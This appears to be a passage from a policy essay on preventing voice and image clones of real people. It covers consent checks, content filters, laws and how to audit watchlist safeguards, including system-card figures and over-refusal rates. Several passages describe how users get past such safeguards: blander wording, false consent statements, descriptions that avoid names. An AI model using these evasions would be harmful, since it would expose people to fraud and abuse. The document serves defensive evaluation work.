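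The main burden of the check on honest users is the time it takes. A rejected speaker can try again with a new sentence, perhaps in a quieter room. Users also have to consent separately to the voice comparison, but the company says it computes the embeddings in memory without storing them and deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training.

These protections do not apply to the company's "instant" clones, which need only 3 to 30 seconds of speech. The company only records the user's statement of consent. Instant clones are less faithful than professional ones, with an average similarity to the real speaker of about 0.65 compared with 0.77, but a caller who has to fool a frightened parent for one minute may not need the better version. Many relatives of a fraudster's target have 30 seconds of speech online but few have five clean minutes, so the weaker check applies where private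 individuals are most exposed. The developers plan to add live verification to instant clones.

#### What consent doesn't settle

A live reading is good evidence that the speaker was present, but it gives little evidence of why they agreed. A violent partner can stand beside someone while they read the sentence. A narrator may agree to a clone for one audiobook and later hear it in an advertisement. A company could limit such reuse by showing the speaker what the clone is for and letting them withdraw permission, protections that a single recording doesn't provide.

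Strict consent also rules out uses that many people would defend. A comedian can't expect a prime minister to read a sentence for a parody. A family can't get consent from a dead grandfather whose voice they want to hear again, and a patient who can no longer speak can't read the sentence aloud. Providers could handle the last two cases by having an employee review applications, which would be slow but involve few people. Satire is harder because the provider would have to knowingly allow users to copy an unwilling person's voice.

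### The complaint against Speechify

The Consumer Reports comparison did not establish that relying on a ticked box was illegal. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to decide that question about Speechify. The federation alleges that the company lets users make realistic voice clones from seconds of audio and relies on little more than a tick-box to verify consent. It argues that this is an unfair and deceptive practice under the FTC Act and also breaks state consumer laws and laws on digital forgery. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the document, titled *Draft Complaint* (2026).

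Speechify doesn't appear to have publicly answered these allegations. Independent tests support part of the factual claim. Speechify blocked no clones in the 2024 test of politicians' voices, and it accepted a self-declaration in the Consumer Reports test a year later. Neither test shows how the product worked in July 2026 or that any particular fraudster used it. The legal argument is less certain, because regulators would have to accept that a company treats consumers unfairly by making a lawful tool too easy to misuse, even though the person harmed is often not its customer.

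The complainants have little reason to expect help from the FTC. In 2024 the commission issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce unlimited fake reviews, partly on the theory that the tool supplied the means to deceive. The commission withdrew the order in December 2025, and the federation objected in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025). The state attorneys general can act without the FTC's permission, so they may be more likely to help.

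If a regulator required proper consent checks, the rule would protect people who are not on any list more directly than a longer list could. It would also push some users towards software that runs on their own computers.

### Rules about what the tool makes

A provider can also judge a request by its content. If it refuses to make any sexual picture of a real person, it protects a schoolgirl and a film star equally. The system only has to decide whether the picture shows a real person and whether it is sexual. If the user uploads a photograph, the system can usually tell from it whether the person is real.

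According to OpenAI, its video generator Sora 2 checked the typed request before making a video, then scanned the finished frames, a description of the scenes and a transcript of the sound. Another model, trained to reason about the company's policies, reviewed the result. If a real person appeared in the video, additional classifiers looked for nonconsensual nudity, graphic violence and certain kinds of fraud. In OpenAI's own tests, these filters stopped nearly all sexual requests involving a real person's likeness.

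Sexual content suits a rule like this best because the harm is usually visible in the picture itself. Cases near the boundary are harder. X's ban on putting real people into revealing clothing also stops a woman from seeing herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. A picture of a religious woman without her headscarf may humiliate her in front of her family, but a nudity filter will allow it. The provider can broaden the rule, but each extension blocks more innocent pictures.

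Deception is much harder to detect from content, because the same picture can be harmless or fraudulent depending on how someone uses it. For example, a scammer could send a man's mother an ordinary photograph of him beside a damaged car and ask her for money. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive material depends on its context and that classifiers can't easily detect it.

Brookman proposed that voice tools should automatically block phrases common in scams. This would catch the laziest fraudsters, but a line such as "I've had an accident, please don't tell Dad" could also appear in a radio play, and most people who type it into a cloning tool may be writing drama. A fraudster whose request is refused can choose blander words and leave the threats to an accomplice on the phone, like the man who spoke to Del Mastro.

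A provider could reduce these drawbacks by connecting the content rule to the consent check. Users could say almost anything lawful in a voice they have proved to be their own, and the scam filter would apply only to unverified voices. The playwright would then have to record the actor's consent, which a theatre company should be able to do.

Content rules do not cover some harmful copies of real people. The Jennifer Crecente chatbot was neither sexual nor fraudulent, and only a rule about consent would have applied to it.

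### Limits on uploads

Most private individuals' likenesses can be copied only from an uploaded photo or video, so a provider can protect these people by refusing the upload. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it restricted uploads of images containing a photorealistic person and allowed no video uploads. Someone with hundreds of pictures of a former partner could therefore do little with them in Sora. To apply the image restriction, the system had to detect that a photograph contained a person, which is much easier than identifying the person.

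The exception was the cameo feature, which was in effect a list of people who had consented, with everyone else treated as having refused. The model could still generate likenesses of some public figures it had learned in training, such as Bryan Cranston, but an upload limit can still help people whose faces the model has never learned.

OpenAI's restriction prevented people from animating harmless photographs, such as a couple's wedding picture or a local history society's old street scene with recognisable people in it. OpenAI presented the restriction as a first step and said it would learn from how people used the product.

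OpenAI later relaxed the rule and let users upload photographs of people if they stated that everyone shown had agreed. This gave families and historians what they wanted, but it replaced a barrier that did not depend on users' honesty with the kind of self-declaration that Consumer Reports had criticised in voice tools. The content filters still applied, so a user who lied about consent should not have been able to make a sexual video, but could have made an embarrassing one. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many uploads relied on false statements.

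Children kept a little more protection. If OpenAI's classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, the system applied stricter thresholds to every video made from it. Because this rule depends on age rather than identity, it can cover a child who is not on any list, although it will sometimes treat a young-looking adult as a child.

### Finding copies of people who enrol

When people enrol voluntarily, a watchlist becomes a service for them. YouTube's likeness detection is the largest example. When YouTube opened the tool to its Partner Program in October 2025, creators had to submit a government ID and a short video of their face to enrol. The system then compared faces in uploaded videos with the enrolled face and showed the creator any likely matches. The creator could request a video's removal, make a copyright claim or do nothing.

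The identity document guards against false enrolment, and the selfie video provides a fresh reference sample. But creators have to give a very large company a face scan and a passport or driving licence, which some will refuse to do. Those who hide their legal name from their audience have a particular reason to hesitate.

The tool looks for faces, so at launch it couldn't help someone whose voice was used over other pictures. It can also list genuine clips, such as an excerpt from the creator's own video on another channel, because a face match doesn't show whether AI made the picture. A match doesn't guarantee removal. YouTube considers factors such as whether the video is realistic and whether it is parody, which protects satirists but leaves the creator waiting for a decision.

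Under the Partner Program rule, a nurse with no channel could not enrol. She could still use YouTube's privacy form, which lets anyone request removal of AI content that imitates their face or voice. But she would first have to find the video herself, which the tool does for enrolled creators. A tool confined to YouTube would also miss the places where fakes of private individuals tend to circulate, such as group chats and pornography sites.

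People can protect an intimate image without enrolling their face. StopNCII, a free service that a British charity runs for adults, lets someone create a hash, a short code calculated from the image, on their own phone without uploading the image itself. Participating companies compare the code with new uploads and can block copies. A similar American service exists for people whose pictures show them under the age of 18. Neither service requires the person to be known to anyone, and both cover AI fakes. However, the victim must already have the image, and a new fake made from the same photograph has a different code, so hashing does little to stop new fakes.

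### What the law offers afterwards

Most of the newer laws on fakes protect everyone, not just the famous, but they differ in the kinds of fake they cover. The table includes proposals because several of the broadest protections are not yet law.

| Measure | Status | Sexual images | Other realistic images | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Yes | No | No |
| US NO FAKES Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
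| Danish copyright amendment | Proposed in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive on violence against women | National laws due by June 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| French criminal code | In force | Yes | Yes, unless obvious or labelled | Yes, unless obvious or labelled |
| UK offences on intimate images | In force | Yes | No | No |
| Personality rights sought by British actors | Campaign demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |

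#### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a genuine picture. Publishing a forgery is punishable by up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and up to three years if it depicts a child.

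For most victims, the removal rules probably matter more than the criminal ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim must identify the image, state in good faith that it is non-consensual, and provide a signature and contact details, but doesn't need a lawyer, a police report or a public profile. Before the Act, many victims depended on a company's goodwill because, as Brookman told the senators, American law often shields platforms from liability for what users post.

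Two days is still long enough for a picture to spread through a school. Pupils can save it and pass it round before anyone files a removal request, and a service that encrypts private messages can't search them for copies. The Act also covers only the publication of an image, so it doesn't require an AI tool to refuse to make one.

The Act also creates a risk for honest users. It has no procedure for an uploader to contest a removal, and it protects platforms that take down lawful material in good faith. A cautious company will therefore remove a picture first and may never review it properly. Someone could try to suppress an embarrassing but genuine news photograph by calling it intimate.

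The Act would not have helped the Maryland school principal whose voice a colleague allegedly faked, because the recording was neither sexual nor an image. The NO FAKES bill would protect someone in that position. The version introduced in April 2025 would give every individual a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a notice. News, commentary and parody would be exempt. The bill would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies of particular people, but probably not a general cloning tool with a consent tick-box.

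Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026, when the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging members to do so, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Some states already go further than federal law. Tennessee, for example, has protected everyone's voice since 2024, not only singers' voices.

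A right to sue is most useful to people who can afford to sue. An actor whose voice sells films can show how much income a copy cost them, and a lawyer may take the case for a share of the damages. A pupil or a shop assistant usually has no lost earnings to claim, and often can't identify the person who made the fake. A rule that requires fakes to be removed within a short deadline helps them more than a broader right they would have to enforce in court.

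#### Denmark, France and the European Union

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to add likeness to copyright law. Anyone, performer or not, could demand the removal of a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice shared without their permission, and could claim compensation. Parody and satire would stay legal, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. Platforms already have staff and forms for copyright complaints, which makes copyright law an attractive route. The objection is that copyright is property that people can sell, so a private individual might sign away their likeness in the small print of an app.

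Onwurah's notes for her own bill, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, cite two articles of the French criminal code that protect a person's image. One already makes it a crime in France to share an AI-generated imitation of someone's image or words without consent, unless the imitation is obvious or labelled. It covers realistic, non-sexual fake recordings of ordinary people, which most other laws omit. The exception suits satirists, but it serves victims less well when someone adds a small label to a cruel video.

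A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual fakes that are likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply, so protection may still depend on which country the victim lives in.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that machines can detect it, and requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they did so. A broadcaster that recreates a dead politician, for example, must tell viewers. This duty to disclose doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a man who fakes his former girlfriend's voice at home doesn't have to disclose it under the Act, although other laws may apply to him.

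#### The British actors' letter

British law makes it an offence to create or share a fake intimate image of someone without their permission, but it gives people no general right to object to other fakes. The Metropolitan Police found no crime in the fake video of the MP George Freeman, and would presumably have reached the same conclusion had the video shown a private citizen.

In November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for "personality rights". The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reports that 5,000 union members signed, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and Olivia Colman. Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026) puts the total at more than 6,000 people. The full letter, on Megaphone UK's petition page *Protect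 Performers*, calls for everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", to have control over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness.

The letter also claims that there are currently "no protections in place", which overlooks the offences on intimate images. The claim is closer to the truth for performers' voices. Inquisitr quotes John Enser, a copyright lawyer, as saying that performers have no direct protection against digital replicas. He thinks a person who copies an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's rights, but those rights may belong to the film studio. Such rights would seldom help someone whose only recordings are family videos.

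Equity's plan would give professional performers a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, and would let everyone object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. The division makes sense because actors need to sell permission, while most people only want to refuse it. The union had already argued in September that the danger wasn't confined to celebrities. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, said in a statement, "These risks are there for anyone" (Equity, 2026).

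Actors can draw attention to a gap that also affects people who aren't famous, but ministers may not close it soon. The government had scheduled a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary culture and media committee, asked in *AI and copyright* (2026) when it would begin and which minister was in charge. The culture department said at the end of November that the consultation would open before the end of the year, and that it wanted to protect people's image "while protecting legitimate innovation". A consultation is an early step, so a new right is unlikely for some time.

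The MP Chi Onwurah has proposed a more sweeping bill that would ban creating a "digital twin" of anyone without their explicit consent. Her definition covers deepfakes and the profiles that technology companies build from people's behaviour. Children under 13 could not give consent. The ban would apply when a twin is created, not just when it is published, which is better for victims. It is also so broad that a novelist might need permission to have a chatbot imitate a living politician. Onwurah used a procedure that lets an MP present an idea in a ten-minute speech, and bills introduced this way seldom become law.

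### What a label does for the victim

A watermark is a signal inside a picture or sound that marks it as artificial. A provenance label is information attached to a file about where it came from. OpenAI used both for Sora 2, adding a visible moving watermark to downloaded videos and attaching details of their origin in C2PA, a format many companies share. It also kept internal tools for recognising its own output.

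Watermarks and labels help most when a victim has to prove that something is fake. The Maryland principal needed to convince his employer and the police that he had never made the remarks, and a detectable watermark in the recording might have settled the matter quickly. If the provider can also link the watermark to an account, the police may learn who made the clip. A label does far less for someone shown in a sexual fake, because the image humiliates her even if her classmates know it is artificial.

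A missing label does not prove that content is genuine, because some tools never add one and ordinary copying can remove it. If people come to expect labels on fakes, they may trust an unlabelled fake more. The Turkish voice service labels every response as AI-generated in the technical header that accompanies the file, but *Alania-2* reports no watermark in the sound. A developer who uses the service can see the header, but someone who hears the voice over the telephone can't.

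Some researchers would rather mark genuine recordings. Visar Berisha of Arizona State University told IT Brew that people may eventually trust only media with proof that it came from the person shown. This could work for a politician's speeches, which a press office can mark before release. It would be much harder for private individuals, who would need every phone and messaging app to do it for them. People might then disbelieve their genuine recordings if they were unmarked.

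A parent on the phone needs to know within a minute whether the caller is their child, and the most useful checks are outside the AI tool. Brookman included accounts from people who had received such calls. A mother in Minnesota thought she heard her daughter crying hysterically, then checked a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. A grandfather began to prepare a payment but stopped when he reasoned that his grandchild's mother would have told him about any real trouble. In New York, a bank teller warned a customer that the call from a grandson asking for $5,000 was a fraud, but the customer didn't believe her because the voice sounded like the grandson's.

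## Testing a list-based safeguard

A provider can't judge its watchlist from complaints alone. Many people never learn that someone has cloned their voice, and many wrongly refused users leave. The provider, or an outside auditor, has to test the tool with requests whose right answer is known. Banks have tested their name screening this way for years, and in New York their directors or senior officers must vouch for the screening.

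### Stating whom the safeguard should protect

An auditor needs a written statement of whom the safeguard protects and from what. A promise to protect "every member of the House of Commons against voice cloning from an uploaded recording" can be tested, but a promise to protect "prominent figures" can't, because it leaves unclear who should be recognised. The statement also needs to specify which uses are allowed, such as a member cloning their own voice, so that the auditor can tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

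If the provider states whom it promises to protect, the auditor can find some gaps before uploading anything. Suppose the provider promises to protect all 650 members but has listed only 600, and the tool recognises 570 of those. Its recall for listed members is 95 per cent, but it protects only about 88 per cent of all members. To close the gap, the provider would need to add 50 members to the list and improve recognition of the 30 listed members the tool misses.

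The Wolfsberg Group expects banks to document what their screening is not designed to detect. A voice company that did the same would have to state that its watchlist does not protect private individuals, and say which other safeguard, if any, does.

### Building the test set

A test that uses only famous voices measures only one kind of mistake. The auditor needs at least four groups.

| Group | What the auditor submits | Right result |
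|---|---|---|
| Listed people | A clear recording or the usual name | Refuse |
| Ordinary variants of listed people | A different speech, a telephone recording, a nickname or another spelling | Refuse |
| Namesakes and sound-alikes | Their own name or voice | Allow |
| Consenting private individuals | Their voice, uploaded once by them and once by a colleague with no proof of consent | Allow the first; refuse the second if the provider promises to protect everyone |

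The private individuals agree to the test beforehand, but the colleague acts like a user who never asked their permission. If the provider has only a watchlist, the tool will probably make both clones. The auditor should report the second one separately, because the watchlist worked as designed and still left the person unprotected.

An auditor who picks the volunteers who sound most like a listed voice will find weaknesses quickly but overstate how often ordinary users have trouble, so the test also needs a random sample of users. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has this problem in its test of image generators. It used language models to write harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft. The final set of 4,600 contains only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the refusal rates describe borderline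 requests rather than typical ones.

Sony AI has published a useful template for testing safeguards on listed people and their variants. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models on celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, using nine prompts for each subject. One prompt gave the name in a fixed phrase, two added a description of up to 60 words, and six described the subject's appearance without the name. A filter that only compares names could catch the first three but not the other six.

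All 11 commercial models refused some requests, but in March 2026 every model still readily produced recognisable characters, celebrities or logos. The prompts may have made the filters seem more effective than they are, because the three that named the subject also gave details such as occupation, which provide a filter with more information. The benchmark also has no namesakes or private individuals, so an auditor would have to add the last two groups in the table.

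### Counting misses and wrong refusals

Hoag and colleagues sorted each result into one of three outcomes: the model refused, it made a picture without a recognisable subject, or it made a picture with one. The second outcome can hide a gap in a watchlist. If a tool draws a stranger when asked for a senator, the watchlist may have missed the name while the model was unable to reproduce the face. A later model that can reproduce the face would then draw the senator.

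The auditor should state what each percentage is a percentage of. In its own tests of British firms, the FCA found that 90 per cent of alerts identified the right sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75 per cent did when the spelling varied slightly. Read literally, these are shares of alerts, so a listed name that raised no alert would not count against a firm. But the regulator presents them as evidence of how well firms find listed people, which would make them closer to recall, so a reader can't be sure which the regulator meant.

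A small test with no misses is weak evidence of high recall. If a tool's true recall is r and the auditor tests n listed people, the chance of seeing no misses is rⁿ. A tool with 95 per cent recall would have no misses in a test of 20 people about 36 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that recall is above 95 per cent, the auditor needs to test 59 people without a miss. For recall above 99 per cent, the number is 299. Each test has to use a different person, because five attempts with one president's voice mostly repeat the same test.

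Measuring wrong refusals requires a larger sample. To show that a tool wrongly refuses fewer than one user in 1,000, the auditor must test about 3,000 innocent recordings without a single refusal. A provider with many users can collect that many recordings fairly easily, but an outside researcher with a few dozen volunteers can't.

Cheng and colleagues' results show why a report should include both rates. They paired their harmless prompts with harmful versions and found that models that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.90. DALL·E 3 on ChatGPT's website responded safely to 82.5 per cent of harmful prompts but refused 51.7 per cent of harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 responded safely to only 19.5 per cent of harmful prompts but refused just 2 per cent of harmless ones. These models are now old, and the prompts don't test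 likenesses, but either rate alone would have given a badly misleading picture of both products.

In the same study, DALL·E 3 refused 18.5 per cent of the harmless prompts when they were sent through OpenAI's programming interface for software developers, about a third of the rate on the website. An auditor therefore has to test the website, the app and the developer interface separately.

### Results by group, and after every change

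A high average can hide poor protection for some people. Suppose a tool recognises 185 of 200 listed politicians, or 92.5 per cent. If it recognises 147 of the 150 who speak English and 38 of the 50 who don't, its recall is 98 per cent for the first group and 76 per cent for the second. Because the second group has only 50 people, the true figure for that group could plausibly lie between about 62 and 87 per cent, so the auditor should test the tool on more politicians who don't speak English before drawing a firm conclusion.

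Hoag and colleagues grouped their subjects by region ("Western" or "Eastern") and by how well known each was at home. Someone auditing a watchlist would also want to compare languages, genders, ages and levels of office, and to include some local politicians. Wrong refusals need the same breakdown, since a tool may mistake women for listed people more often than it does men.

Settings that look purely technical can make screening systems miss names from some groups. The FCA found that some systems excluded one-word names by default. Such names are common in Indonesia, so this default could leave many Indonesians unscreened. In other systems, including a title with a name lowered the match score below the threshold. Some systems also failed without raising an alert when a very long name exceeded the character limit. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software vendor why the system had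 missed a name.

The auditor should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the list, the threshold or the model. Reusing the same items shows what the change did. But developers may gradually tune the product to a test they know, so some items should be new or kept secret from them. Each test should also run through the live product, from upload to refusal. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed connection between two systems left some transactions unscreened for an extended period. Testing the matching software alone would not have revealed this fault.

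The Wolfsberg Group advises a bank that has missed a match to find the cause and consider a "lookback", a search of past transactions for others that the same fault let through. A voice provider could search its existing clones for the person it had missed, but only if it had kept the clones or their embeddings, which some companies promise to delete.

### What banks must show

New York's Part 504 makes much of this procedure a legal duty. Fisch and Boucher (2016) report in *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* that the rule was the first of its kind and covers state-licensed banks, branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters, among others. The state's Department of Financial Services had concluded that there were weaknesses in how such firms monitored and filtered payments.

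The rule, as published in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, requires a board resolution or a senior officer's finding by 15 April each year. The signatories state that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm that the programme complies and that, to the best of their knowledge, it does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016) lists the same terms and gives April 2018 as the date of the first filings. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

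As Justia sets out the requirements, a firm must support that signature by testing its sanctions filter from end to end, before and after launch, including the input data, the matching logic and the results. It must keep checking that its list and threshold settings suit its risks. It also needs a procedure for controlling and auditing changes. If it finds a serious weakness, it must document the weakness and the planned repair, and let the regulator inspect the document.

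Part 504 sets no minimum recall and no maximum rate of false positives. A firm must document the thresholds it uses to detect suspicious patterns of payments, but for the name filter it must document only the "intent and design". The Wolfsberg Group's voluntary guidance goes further by recommending a documented rationale for threshold settings. It also recommends a responsible person who understands both sanctions and the software, regular figures for managers, and testing by people independent of those who run the system, such as an internal audit team.

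A signed finding doesn't prove that the filter works. When OFSI fined Bank of Scotland, it looked at both whether the bank had controls and how well they worked in practice. Still, a named officer who has to sign every April has a strong reason to ask for the test results.

AI providers seldom have a comparable duty, but X and xAI have accepted something similar. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the two companies had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. Both committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). The commissioner reserved judgement on whether these measures would be effective. Much will depend on what the auditors test, because an audit that covered only celebrities would miss most of the people in such pictures.

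### Applying the procedure to ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI released its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, with a system card that reports safety tests. A language model first checks the written request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. If the request goes ahead, a second model, trained to reason about the user's intent, checks the text and any uploaded picture, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. The card doesn't mention a watchlist, and these checks assess what the picture would show, but an auditor can still ask which people they protect.

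OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. It compared both versions, Sunburst for detailed work and the faster Flare, with the previous model, Images 2.0.

| Prompts and model | Safe picture made | Unsafe picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All prompts, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
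| All prompts, Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Mixed category, Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Mixed category, Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Mixed category, Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

With Sunburst, 1.09 per cent of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. The figure is low mainly because the model usually produced a harmless picture in response to a harmful request. Of the prompts that did lead to an unsafe result, the safeguards stopped about 95 per cent.

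Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall in the mixed category, where the rate was 1.64 per cent. That category also includes religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system and requests based on images, so the rate for real people alone could be much higher or lower. Some fakes of real people may also be counted in the sexual and political categories, where Sunburst's rates were 0.52 and 0.35 per cent.

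OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used. The overall percentages fit the 3,112 prompts of its April test, which would mean about 34 unsafe pictures from Sunburst and 51 from Images 2.0. The mixed category seems to have had roughly 900 prompts and 15 unsafe pictures, so its true rate could plausibly be from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown between the new models and the old one was statistically significant, so the improvement from 1.64 to 1.09 per cent may be chance.

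Comparing all three models on the same prompts was good practice, because results from different cards can't be compared directly. In April, OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 let through 27 unsafe pictures from 3,112 prompts, or 0.87 per cent. The September card lists 1.64 per cent for the same product. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Comparing April's 0.87 with September's 1.09 would have suggested that the newer product was worse.

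The April card gave more detail on the separate layers. The check on pictures caught 87.3 per cent of unsafe images and the check on prompts caught 77.2 per cent. Together they missed 3.9 per cent, compared with the roughly 2.9 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated, so requests that got past one layer were more likely to get past the other. A slower mode that reasons before drawing had a lower combined recall, 87.5 per cent against 96.1, but let through unsafe pictures at about the same rate because it made far fewer of them.

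Neither card gives a rate of wrong refusals, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. All the test prompts were attempts to get forbidden pictures, so they can't show how often the system refuses a harmless request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports an output of more than 3 billion images a week. At that volume, one wrong refusal for every hundred pictures made would mean about 30 million wrong refusals a week.

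The results don't separate public figures from private individuals either. This gap is more serious than it was for older models because OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at preserving the people in a user's reference photographs. From the average alone, readers couldn't tell if a system was very good at blocking fake pictures of a president being arrested but poor at blocking the same picture of a teacher.

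OpenAI could close both gaps with one experiment. It could take a set of harmful requests, such as a fake police photograph, and a matching set of harmless ones, such as a birthday card, and run each request with a listed politician, a namesake and a consenting private individual. The harmful requests would show whether the private individual gets the same protection as the politician, and the harmless ones would show which people the safeguard blocks by mistake.

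### How much a better list can achieve

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 harmful attempts target listed people. A variation adds a consent check that stops half of the attempts in each group.

| Safeguard | Stopped, listed people | Stopped, everyone else | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with 90% recall | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| List with 99% recall | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Consent check that stops half | 50 | 450 | 500 |
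| List with 90% recall and the consent check | 95 | 450 | 545 |

Raising recall from 90 to 99 per cent would be a considerable technical achievement, since it removes nine-tenths of the misses, but it would stop only nine more attempts. The consent check is much less reliable for any one person but stops 500 attempts, because it applies to all 1,000. The last row assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A user skilled enough to disguise a president's voice may also be good at faking consent, which would lower the total number of attempts stopped.

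All these numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown, including the share of attempts that target listed people. If that share were 60 per cent instead of 10, the list with 90 per cent recall would stop 540 attempts, more than the consent check. Nobody has measured what share of attempts a consent check stops in ordinary use, or how many of the users it stops then succeed with another tool. A provider could estimate the share aimed at listed people by having staff review a random sample of clones, including clones nobody complained about.

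Counting attempts also treats them all as equally harmful. If an attempt on a listed person does k times as much harm on average as one on anybody else, the list with 90 per cent recall prevents 90k units of harm and the consent check prevents 50k + 450. The list prevents more harm once k exceeds 11.25. Some election fakes might be that much more harmful, but a fake celebrity advertisement may do less harm than a sexual picture of a schoolgirl. An auditor can't settle such comparisons by testing, but can report election fakes, fraud and sexual images separately so that readers can apply their own weights.
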